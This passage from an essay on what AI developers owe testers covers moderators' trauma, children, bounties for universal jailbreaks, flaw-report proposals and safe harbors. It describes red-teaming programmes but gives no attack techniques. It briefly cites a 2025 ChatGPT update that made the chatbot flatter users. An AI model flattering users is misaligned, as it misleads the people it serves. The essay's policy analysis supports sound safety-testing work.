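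The work ended eight months early. In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot, collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI, and delivered 1,400 of them. Some carried OpenAI's label for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had sent instructions mentioning illegal categories only after the pilot began. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Sama then cancelled all its projects for OpenAI. Four employees said their managers attributed the cancellation instead to an earlier Time article about the Facebook moderators.

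Most of the labellers moved to other work without the bonus of about $70 a month for handling explicit text, and some lost their jobs. Managers said they did not want to expose staff to such content again. One worker recalled answering that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families". The cancellation spared them the material but cost them income, so it is hard to call it a fair solution. They needed the same work on better terms, or other work that paid as much.

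*In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that Sama's Facebook moderators included migrants and refugees who felt unable to turn the work down. One of them, an Ethiopian whom Hellerstein calls Wabe, had been tortured and imprisoned at home and could not go back. A few weeks into the job, he opened a video of a massacre in Ethiopia's civil war and recognised the victims as friends he had grown up with. He asked for a five-minute break, and his supervisor refused. Wabe's background presumably made him useful as a moderator, because he knew the conflict far better than an outsider would, but it also meant that he might know the people killed in the videos.

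These accounts are several years old, and more recent evidence is patchy. The moderators Gauthier and colleagues surveyed for their 2025 study were still doing similar work for contractors. An engineer in *Organization Matters* described a "massive, third-party team" that labels harmful AI output for her industry. Gillespie and colleagues also see growing efforts to move red-teaming to outside vendors, often overseas, where the workers are harder to trace and protect. The Kenyan moderators' lawsuits continue.

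### Relief, or a second group of people?

A defender of open testing might hope that the public could take some of this load off low-paid workers. A million people who each see one nasty message may suffer less than thirty workers who each see hundreds every week, and members of the public are better off on average than those workers. This shift would be an improvement under the first standard.

But the public and the labellers do different jobs. Sama's workers sorted known abuse to help train a filter to recognise it, while people who try out a chatbot find where the filter fails. Somebody then has to check their findings, as crowdworkers did for BlenderBot 3, and new examples may go back to labellers to improve the filter.

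Public testing can help paid workers if it relies on complaints from people who have already seen something bad. These complaints are unreliable labels, as BlenderBot's were, but they could still reduce the number of messages a paid worker has to read. An event that invites thousands of people to provoke insults from an AI system creates new abusive material and probably gives paid staff more to sort.

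Machines are more likely than volunteers to relieve the labellers. An interviewee in *Organization Matters* described this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because people had to label harmful content to train the tools meant to spare them from it. Better models have made that less of an obstacle. A company that automates nine-tenths of its labelling can afford to treat the remaining labellers much better, but Gillespie and colleagues worry that automation could also hide these people and draw money away from their care.

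### Children

Organisers disagree about whether children should test AI systems. Meta's demo and the national exercise with the US standards institute admitted only adults. DEF CON's 2023 event let children take part, but Gillespie and colleagues mention the children only briefly, so it is unclear which tasks they tried or whether anything upset them. A child who got a chatbot to make an arithmetic mistake probably enjoyed it, but the event also had tasks about racism and atrocities.

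Far more children come across failures in ordinary products. A teenager who presses thumbs-down in ChatGPT is doing a little unpaid testing, usually without thinking of it that way. An age limit may not keep younger children out if they only have to tick a box.

The conflict between protection and inclusion is hardest to resolve for children. They use chatbots in ways adults may not guess, and a system tested only by adults may fail them. But they are less able to judge what they are agreeing to. MacKay describes a similar difficulty in research on the effects of crowding, where psychologists had to decide whether to study autistic children, whom they expected to suffer most from it. MacKay and Saylor generally prefer inclusion, but they doubt that this preference can justify placing heavier burdens on children, and they leave the question open.

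For most AI testing, a developer can avoid the choice. Adult red-teamers already pretend to be other people, and they can write as a lonely twelve-year-old would. One interviewee in *Organization Matters*, a product manager for a school AI system, said his team also tested for misleading answers that were "not good" for young students, a broader standard than the team's usual one for harm. Children can help check for answers like these without being asked to make the system say something cruel. Asking a ten-year-old whether a homework helper's explanation makes sense exposes her to very little harm, and she is a better judge of it than the engineers.

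## What developers owe the people who test for them

A developer can decide how to treat its testers without settling which of the four views is right. People who think that exposure creates a duty of care will want testers to get a plain warning before a test, as will those who think that release is an experiment. Even the argument for open, unpaid testing depends on such a warning, because it holds that testers take part freely and know what they are doing.

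The views differ more over who is owed which duties. Some duties protect everyone a system might affect, while others grow with how much the developer asks of a person and gains from her. The table lists the duties in the order they arise. "Openness" stands for the case for open testing, "pay" for the argument that testers deserve to be paid, "care" for the duty of care, and "research" for the view that releasing a system is an experiment on people.

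| Stage | What the developer should do | Views that support it most | Who can claim it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Test for harms it can foresee | Care, research | Everyone, including third parties |
| Invitation | Explain plainly what it wants and what people may see | Research, care, openness | Everyone who uses the system |
| Invitation | Keep children away from tasks that call for abuse | Care, research | All children |
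| Invitation | Offer a real choice of subjects | Care | People whose tasks it sets |
| Testing | Let people stop without losing anything | All four | Everyone |
| Testing | Limit exposure and provide support | Care | Testers, in proportion to their exposure |
| Testing | Promise not to sue or ban good-faith testers | Openness | Everyone who follows the published rules |
| Afterwards | Acknowledge reports, then fix the fault or explain why not | Openness, pay | Everyone who reports a fault |
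| Afterwards | Give credit | Pay | Anyone whose finding it uses and who wants credit |
| Afterwards | Pay | Pay | People who give a lot of time or find something valuable |
| Afterwards | Publish what it learned | Openness, research | The public |
| Afterwards | Repair harm to third parties | Research, care | The people harmed |

### Before release

Developers protect the most people by testing in-house, because this also helps those who never agreed to take part. In-house testing could have spared ChatGPT's users the April 2025 update that made the chatbot flatter them.

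Almost any failure looks foreseeable in hindsight, so this duty needs a limit. It could reasonably cover only harms that an earlier model has caused, that another company has reported, or that the developer's own testers have raised. The duty would then have covered flattery in April 2025 without requiring anyone to guess that GPT-4o might imitate a user's voice.

A developer also has to stop looking for faults at some point and release its system. Suppose it has fixed the easy faults, and finding the next one would cost $5,000 with paid testers or $1,000 through a public bounty after release. If the fault is bad advice about medicines that reaches 50 people before anyone reports it, and costs each of them $200 on average, relying on the public costs $11,000 in total. The developer pays only $1,000 of that, so it will release too soon if it considers only its own budget.

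If the fault is a tasteless joke that does $1 of harm to each of the 50 people, the total is $1,050, and public testing is the cheaper way to find it. Money is a crude measure of damage to someone's health, but the comparison shows why a developer should test longer for some harms than for others.

In-house testing exposes staff instead of the public, which is one more reason to leave known kinds of abuse to machines.

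### At the invitation

Anyone who opens a demo should learn in a few sentences what the developer wants from them and what might go wrong. A notice could read: "This chatbot is unfinished. It may insult you or invent things about real people. We use complaints to improve it and don't pay for them." This notice is far shorter than most terms of service and more informative. It may not make an insult hurt less, and it doesn't help the people the chatbot invents things about.

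An age limit matters most when a developer asks people to provoke abuse, and in that case it should be 18. In an ordinary product that admits teenagers, the developer can at least make reporting easy for them. A thirteen-year-old who sees something horrible should be able to flag it with one click, without describing or rereading it.

Testers can choose their subjects freely only if they can refuse one without penalty or explanation. Organisers could ask them to mark the subjects they won't test on a private form before anyone assigns the tasks. If the testers are contractors, the person who reads the form shouldn't be the one who decides whether to renew their contracts. Testers who belong to a group that people often insult should also choose for themselves. Some will want to test for those insults because they know them best, and others will prefer an unrelated subject, such as arithmetic.

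### During the test

A demo user can stop testing by closing the window. A contractor can stop as easily only if she keeps her fee for the session. All four views support letting her keep the fee, since a tester who can't afford to leave isn't really a volunteer, and a company that relies on her need for money is taking advantage of it.

People who test alone are harder to support, but a developer can often identify them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) quotes OpenAI's description of how it enforced its rules for GPT-4. Automated systems looked for prompts that broke the company's policies, and OpenAI could warn, suspend or ban users who repeatedly sent them. The people most likely to trigger such a system include both criminals and the enthusiasts who see the most disturbing material.

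A developer could use the same system to help the enthusiasts. For example, after fifty flagged answers in a week, it could show the user a short message about taking breaks, with links to a reporting form and sources of help. No employee would have to read the user's conversations. The message would annoy some people, but it would be kinder than first contacting them with a suspension.

### Afterwards

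A developer can't write a personal reply to everyone who presses thumbs-down, but it can publish a summary of what users complained about and what it changed. In Wan and colleagues' index, which scores companies on what they disclose, a company earns the point for feedback only if it gives users a way to send it and summarises the main kinds it receives.

Someone who sends a careful report deserves an individual answer. If the developer decides not to fix the fault, it should give a reason, such as that the model is behaving as intended or that fixing it would cause worse problems. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, outsiders can't tell which reports OpenAI's safety bounty has accepted, or why. A public list of decisions, without the dangerous details, would also save later testers from spending weeks on something the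 company has already rejected.

Crediting testers by name costs a developer almost nothing, but the developer should ask them first. Some testers want their names on a public page where future employers can find them, while others don't want to be named next to a description of the abuse they got a model to write.

A developer should pay testers for their time when it sets the task, and reward them for valuable findings it didn't commission. Publishing the findings also benefits people the developer can't pay individually, including users of other companies' systems.

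A third party, such as a woman whom a chatbot has called a terrorist, may have no account with the developer, so she needs a way to complain without opening one. The developer should stop the system from repeating the claim. If the chatbot told a landlord that a prospective tenant was a criminal, and the developer can find the conversation, sending the landlord a correction may help the tenant more than an apology would. If the tenant has already lost the flat and can show that the claim was the reason, the developer should compensate him.

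### When a developer owes more

Three facts about a tester's situation determine how far the developer's duties go beyond the basic ones.

- **Solicitation** is how far the developer asks for the testing or directs it. At one end, a company merely expects that people will come across faults. At the other, it assigns tasks and expects someone to finish them.
- **Intensity** is how much disturbing material a person sees, how bad it is, how long the work goes on, and whether she has to help write it.
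- **Profit** is what the developer gains from this person's testing, including any wages it saves. The company's total profits don't matter here. A rich company owes no more than a poor one for a report that neither can use.

A developer has a stronger duty to limit testers' work and support them if the work is intense, and a stronger duty to pay and credit them if it profits from what they do. Both duties are stronger still if the developer asked for the testing, because a developer that plans the work can foresee the strain and budget for the cost.

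It would be a mistake to combine the developer's gain and the strain on the tester into a single score, because they create different obligations. Someone who saves a company $50,000 in a pleasant afternoon should get a good fee but doesn't need counselling, while someone who does weeks of disturbing work for a charity needs protection even though nobody profits.

A developer can solicit work through its actions as well as its announcements. A company that builds a reporting form, answers the people who use it and trains its next model on their reports has solicited that work, even if it never invited anyone to do it.

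### Four testers

The scale gives quite different results for four invented people. The figures use the earlier example, in which a hired tester costs $25 an hour and each new fault costs $625 to $1,250 to find.

| | Casual user | Event volunteer | Hobbyist | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she does | Clicks thumbs-down on a bad job application | Tests for 50 minutes at a weekend event | Tests at home for 200 hours over a year | Tests for 200 hours over ten weeks |
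| Solicitation | A button | An invitation and a list of tasks | None at first | Assigned work |
| Intensity | Very low | Usually low | High | High |
| Profit from her work | Close to nothing | About $21 in wages saved, at most | $2,500 to $5,000, if she finds four new faults | Probably more than her $5,000 fee |
| What she can claim beyond the basic duties | A share in published findings | A briefing, a choice of tasks, confidential help afterwards and news of the results | Replies, credit, rewards for useful findings, and advice on strain | A fair wage, limits on exposure, and care that continues after the contract |

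A casual user has very little claim to payment, since the developer learns almost nothing from a single click. She can reasonably expect to know that the company uses her complaint, and to have a simple way to refuse. A volunteer who has given up an hour for a cause should hear what came of it. For most volunteers, a letter six months later listing the faults the developers fixed would be a better reward than $21.

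It is harder to say what a developer owes the hobbyist. She has worked as many hours as the contractor and seen much the same material, but nobody asked her to start. A developer can't owe wages to everyone who decides to work on its behalf, because then anyone could test for a year unasked and demand payment.

The developer owes her more once it begins to rely on her. Suppose that after 30 hours she sends her third useful report, and an engineer thanks her and asks her to look further into the problem. The developer has now asked for the work that follows. It should either offer her a contract, which would cost $4,250 for the remaining 170 hours, or tell her plainly that it doesn't intend to pay for her time and that she shouldn't feel obliged to continue. If she does continue, she still has a claim to a reward for each valuable finding.

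The contractor has the clearest claims, and some practical guidance already exists for her case. In 2022 the Partnership on AI published guidelines for companies that buy "data enrichment", its term for human work such as labelling data and judging a model's answers. It recommends that companies choose a suitable way of paying and pay everyone more than the local living wage. They should also run a pilot first, pick workers who suit the task, give them instructions that someone has checked, and set up regular ways for workers to communicate with the company.

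A company that pays by the item can't know whether it is paying a living wage until it has seen how long an item takes, which a pilot can show. If a worker needs six minutes to read and label a long passage, 10 cents a passage comes to a dollar an hour. A pilot can also show that people start sleeping badly in the second week, before the company has given the job to hundreds of workers.

The guidelines deal with paid work, so they don't help hobbyists. In a separate working draft, the Partnership on AI lists red-teaming and bug bounties among the ways to invite users, advocates and other members of the public to attack a product. Neither document may cover someone who is invited as a member of the public but ends up doing a data worker's job.

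Outsiders also have trouble checking how companies treat their data workers. An index by Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed, among other things, how they paid these workers, where the workers lived and what protections they had. IBM was the only company to meet all 12 of the index's standards for disclosing how it acquired data. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI met none.

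### The 2025 proposal for flaw reports

*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors, presents the most detailed proposal for handling reports. As Longpre and Appel explain, the proposal has four parts: a standard report form, a safe harbor, flaw bounties, and a centre that passes each report to everyone who needs it.

A standard report gives the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps that reproduce it and the policies it breaks. For flaws in a model's answers, the finder should also state how often the bad answer appears. If the hobbyist gets dangerous advice about painkillers, for example, she might ask the same question 50 times and find that 12 of the answers are dangerous. An engineer can learn much more from that 24 percent rate than from a screenshot, and can use it later to check whether a repair has worked.

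*A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, says the safe harbor should cover punitive account bans as well as lawsuits. Researchers are much more likely to be banned than sued, and a ban can suddenly end a project.

Flaws often transfer between models, so a trick that works on one may work on several. A finder who tells only one company leaves the others exposed, but if she publishes the trick to warn everyone, criminals learn it too. Under the proposal, she would send one report to the coordination centre, which would work out who builds or uses the affected systems. The centre would also keep a public record of known flaws and what developers were doing about them.

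Longpre and Appel want finders to be able to report anonymously and still exchange messages with the developer. This would help an employee or a student who fears trouble. But anonymity makes some of the developer's other duties harder to carry out, since a company can't easily pay or credit someone it can't identify, and can't check on her a month later. The finder should decide whether she values anonymity more than these benefits.

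The form suits researchers better than ordinary users, because few people will repeat a conversation 50 times after a chatbot insults them. The thumbs-down button is still the right tool for ordinary users, provided someone at the company looks for patterns in the complaints and investigates them properly.

### What developers had adopted by late 2026

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* cites an earlier study of seven leading companies, which found that none fully protected outside researchers. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in its chatbot's output.

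By 2026, several AI developers paid testers for finding some kinds of flaws. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compared nine developers' bounties, using evidence up to June 3. The table combines its findings with changes OpenAI made later. A universal jailbreak is one that defeats a model's safeguards across many different questions.

| Developer | What it pays outsiders to find | Secrecy |
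|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Universal jailbreaks on biology, in a private programme, for up to $35,000; ordinary security flaws | Nondisclosure agreement in the private programme |
| OpenAI | Certain harmful behaviour by agents; universal jailbreaks on biology, in a private programme, for up to $50,000 | Nondisclosure agreement in the private programme |
| Google | Abuse and security problems in its AI products, for up to $20,000 | Finders choose when to publish but should give notice |
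| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, such as ways to extract training data, for $500 to $30,000 | Finders give Meta a reasonable time first |
| xAI | Ordinary security flaws only | Findings stay confidential until xAI closes the report |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | No public bounty found | Not applicable |

The rewards show what the companies worry about. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in an earlier round, which it described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. OpenAI doubled its top reward for biology in July 2026 and also pays for answers that reveal proprietary information about its models' reasoning. Companies have good reason to fear biological weapons and an understandable reason to protect their secrets, but someone who reports offensive answers still has little chance of a reward from any of them.

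Companies have adopted the safe harbor less consistently. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bounties for clients, released a model text called the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A company that adopts the statement exempts good-faith research from any terms of service that would interfere with the work. The company also promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing its safeguards. If someone else sues her over the research, the company will confirm on request that she acted in good faith.

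This text closes a gap in legal protection. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would stop bringing criminal charges over good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. Making a chatbot produce a racist joke, for example, involves no break-in, so it is unclear whether it counts as security research.

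Companies can choose whether to adopt the statement, and the largest developers have kept more control. Anthropic's policy dated May 2026 has its own safe harbor, but the company decides "in our sole determination" who has acted in good faith. The policy deals with flaws in the company's code and infrastructure. It asks people who find harmful answers or jailbreaks to report them by email, and it is unclear whether the safe harbor covers those people. OpenAI made no promise about lawsuits or bans in its announcement of the safety bounty.

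Anthropic's policy does well on several other duties. The company promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, keep the finder informed and credit her if she agrees. It also lets her report a similar flaw to other companies, which is the closest any of these policies comes to the coordination centre. But these promises are part of the security programme. Longpre and Appel criticise companies that offer only an email address for non-security flaws, because email doesn't let a finder stay anonymous or help the company sort reports.

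IBM scored highest on monitoring models after release in Wan and colleagues' index, which they completed in December 2025. It met all seven standards, including a public bounty that covered its model, a clear process for reporting flaws and a published policy on legal action against good-faith testers. OpenAI met five and Anthropic four, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none. The index scores companies on what they disclose about their policies, so a high score doesn't prove that testers are happy with them. IBM's example shows that a large company can publish all of this and remain viable, though IBM sells mainly to other companies and doesn't have hundreds of millions of chatbot users to respond to.

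### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can download and run a copy. These developers may never see the conversations people have with those copies or receive complaints about them. The Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai released the weights of their leading models without safeguards that resist tampering. It also found no public bounty from any of the three.

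Developers who can't recall a faulty copy of their model have a stronger duty to test it before release. Even if they don't know who is using the model, they can include a plain warning, publish an address for reports and keep a public list of known faults.

Most of the remaining duties pass to whoever offers the model to the public. If a small company builds a companion chatbot on a downloaded model, it invites the users and earns the money, so it should handle their complaints. It may not be able to repair the model, though, and the maker may not hear about the fault. Wan and colleagues report that even IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses, lack information from the companies that use their models. The licence could require companies to send reports to the maker, and a coordination centre could pass on reports from other sources.

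Open weights also benefit testers. A hobbyist who runs a model on her own computer can't lose access because the developer closes her account, and she can repeat an experiment knowing that the model hasn't changed. But the developer can't message her to suggest a break, and if she has removed the model's safeguards, the developer has much less responsibility for what she sees.

### Firms that can't afford to pay

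A start-up with four employees can't run a bounty like Google's, but it can meet most of the duties in the list. A clear notice, a courteous reply, a public thank-you and a promise not to sue cost very little, and they are enough for casual help.

A firm that can't afford to protect and pay people for intensive testing, such as 200 hours of disturbing work, should ask for less of it, even if volunteers are willing to do more. It can invite people to report what they come across in ordinary use, run automated tests for the worst abuse, or leave the riskiest features out until it has more money.

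Many small firms build on a larger company's model, and the larger company should then pay part of what testers are owed. If a tester finds that a start-up's homework helper encourages self-harm because of a fault in the underlying model, the model's maker benefits from the discovery and can usually afford to reward the tester. A shared fund, such as the tax that Bartolo and colleagues proposed, would spread the cost further.

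### Driving testing behind closed doors

Defenders of open testing worry that a long list of duties would make developers stop testing with the public. Suppose that checking ages, screening for vulnerability and offering counselling cost $3 per user. For a demo with a million users, that would be $3 million, enough to pay contractors for 120,000 hours of testing. The developer would probably close the demo. Each contractor would then see far more abuse, and journalists would lose their chance to try the system before it became a product.

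This is a good reason to keep the duties owed to everyone cheap. A notice, a way to stop and a summary of complaints cost about the same for a million users as for a thousand. Developers owe the expensive duties only to people they ask to do intensive work, and a company that wants a few hundred such people can budget for those duties.

A developer might still avoid even the duties that are easy to meet by cancelling the demo and selling the finished product a month later. Customers would then encounter the same faults with less warning. The duties should therefore depend on what people are likely to encounter and what the company does with their reports, regardless of whether it calls the release a demo, a beta or a product.

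Some testing, such as the bounties on biology, has become private. Developers restricted it because the subject is dangerous, and lighter duties towards the public wouldn't have prevented that.

The safe harbor, by contrast, makes open testing safer for testers and places little burden on the developer. Its main risk is that a criminal will claim to be a researcher. HackerOne's text deals with this by excluding people who withhold their findings until someone pays them, or who do unnecessary damage. Disputes will remain, and a tester has some reason to doubt a promise of protection when the company that made it also decides whether she qualifies. Testers would have more reason to trust an outside arbiter, perhaps the coordination centre.

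A legal promise doesn't fix a system's flaws by itself, either. ARVA, a non-profit that works on flaws in AI systems, supported an open letter asking developers for voluntary safe harbors, and argued that such policies could give organisations a chance to learn how to turn reports into repairs. That ability may be the scarcest part of the arrangement, since a developer can write a warning in an afternoon but needs engineers with free time to act on what its testers find.
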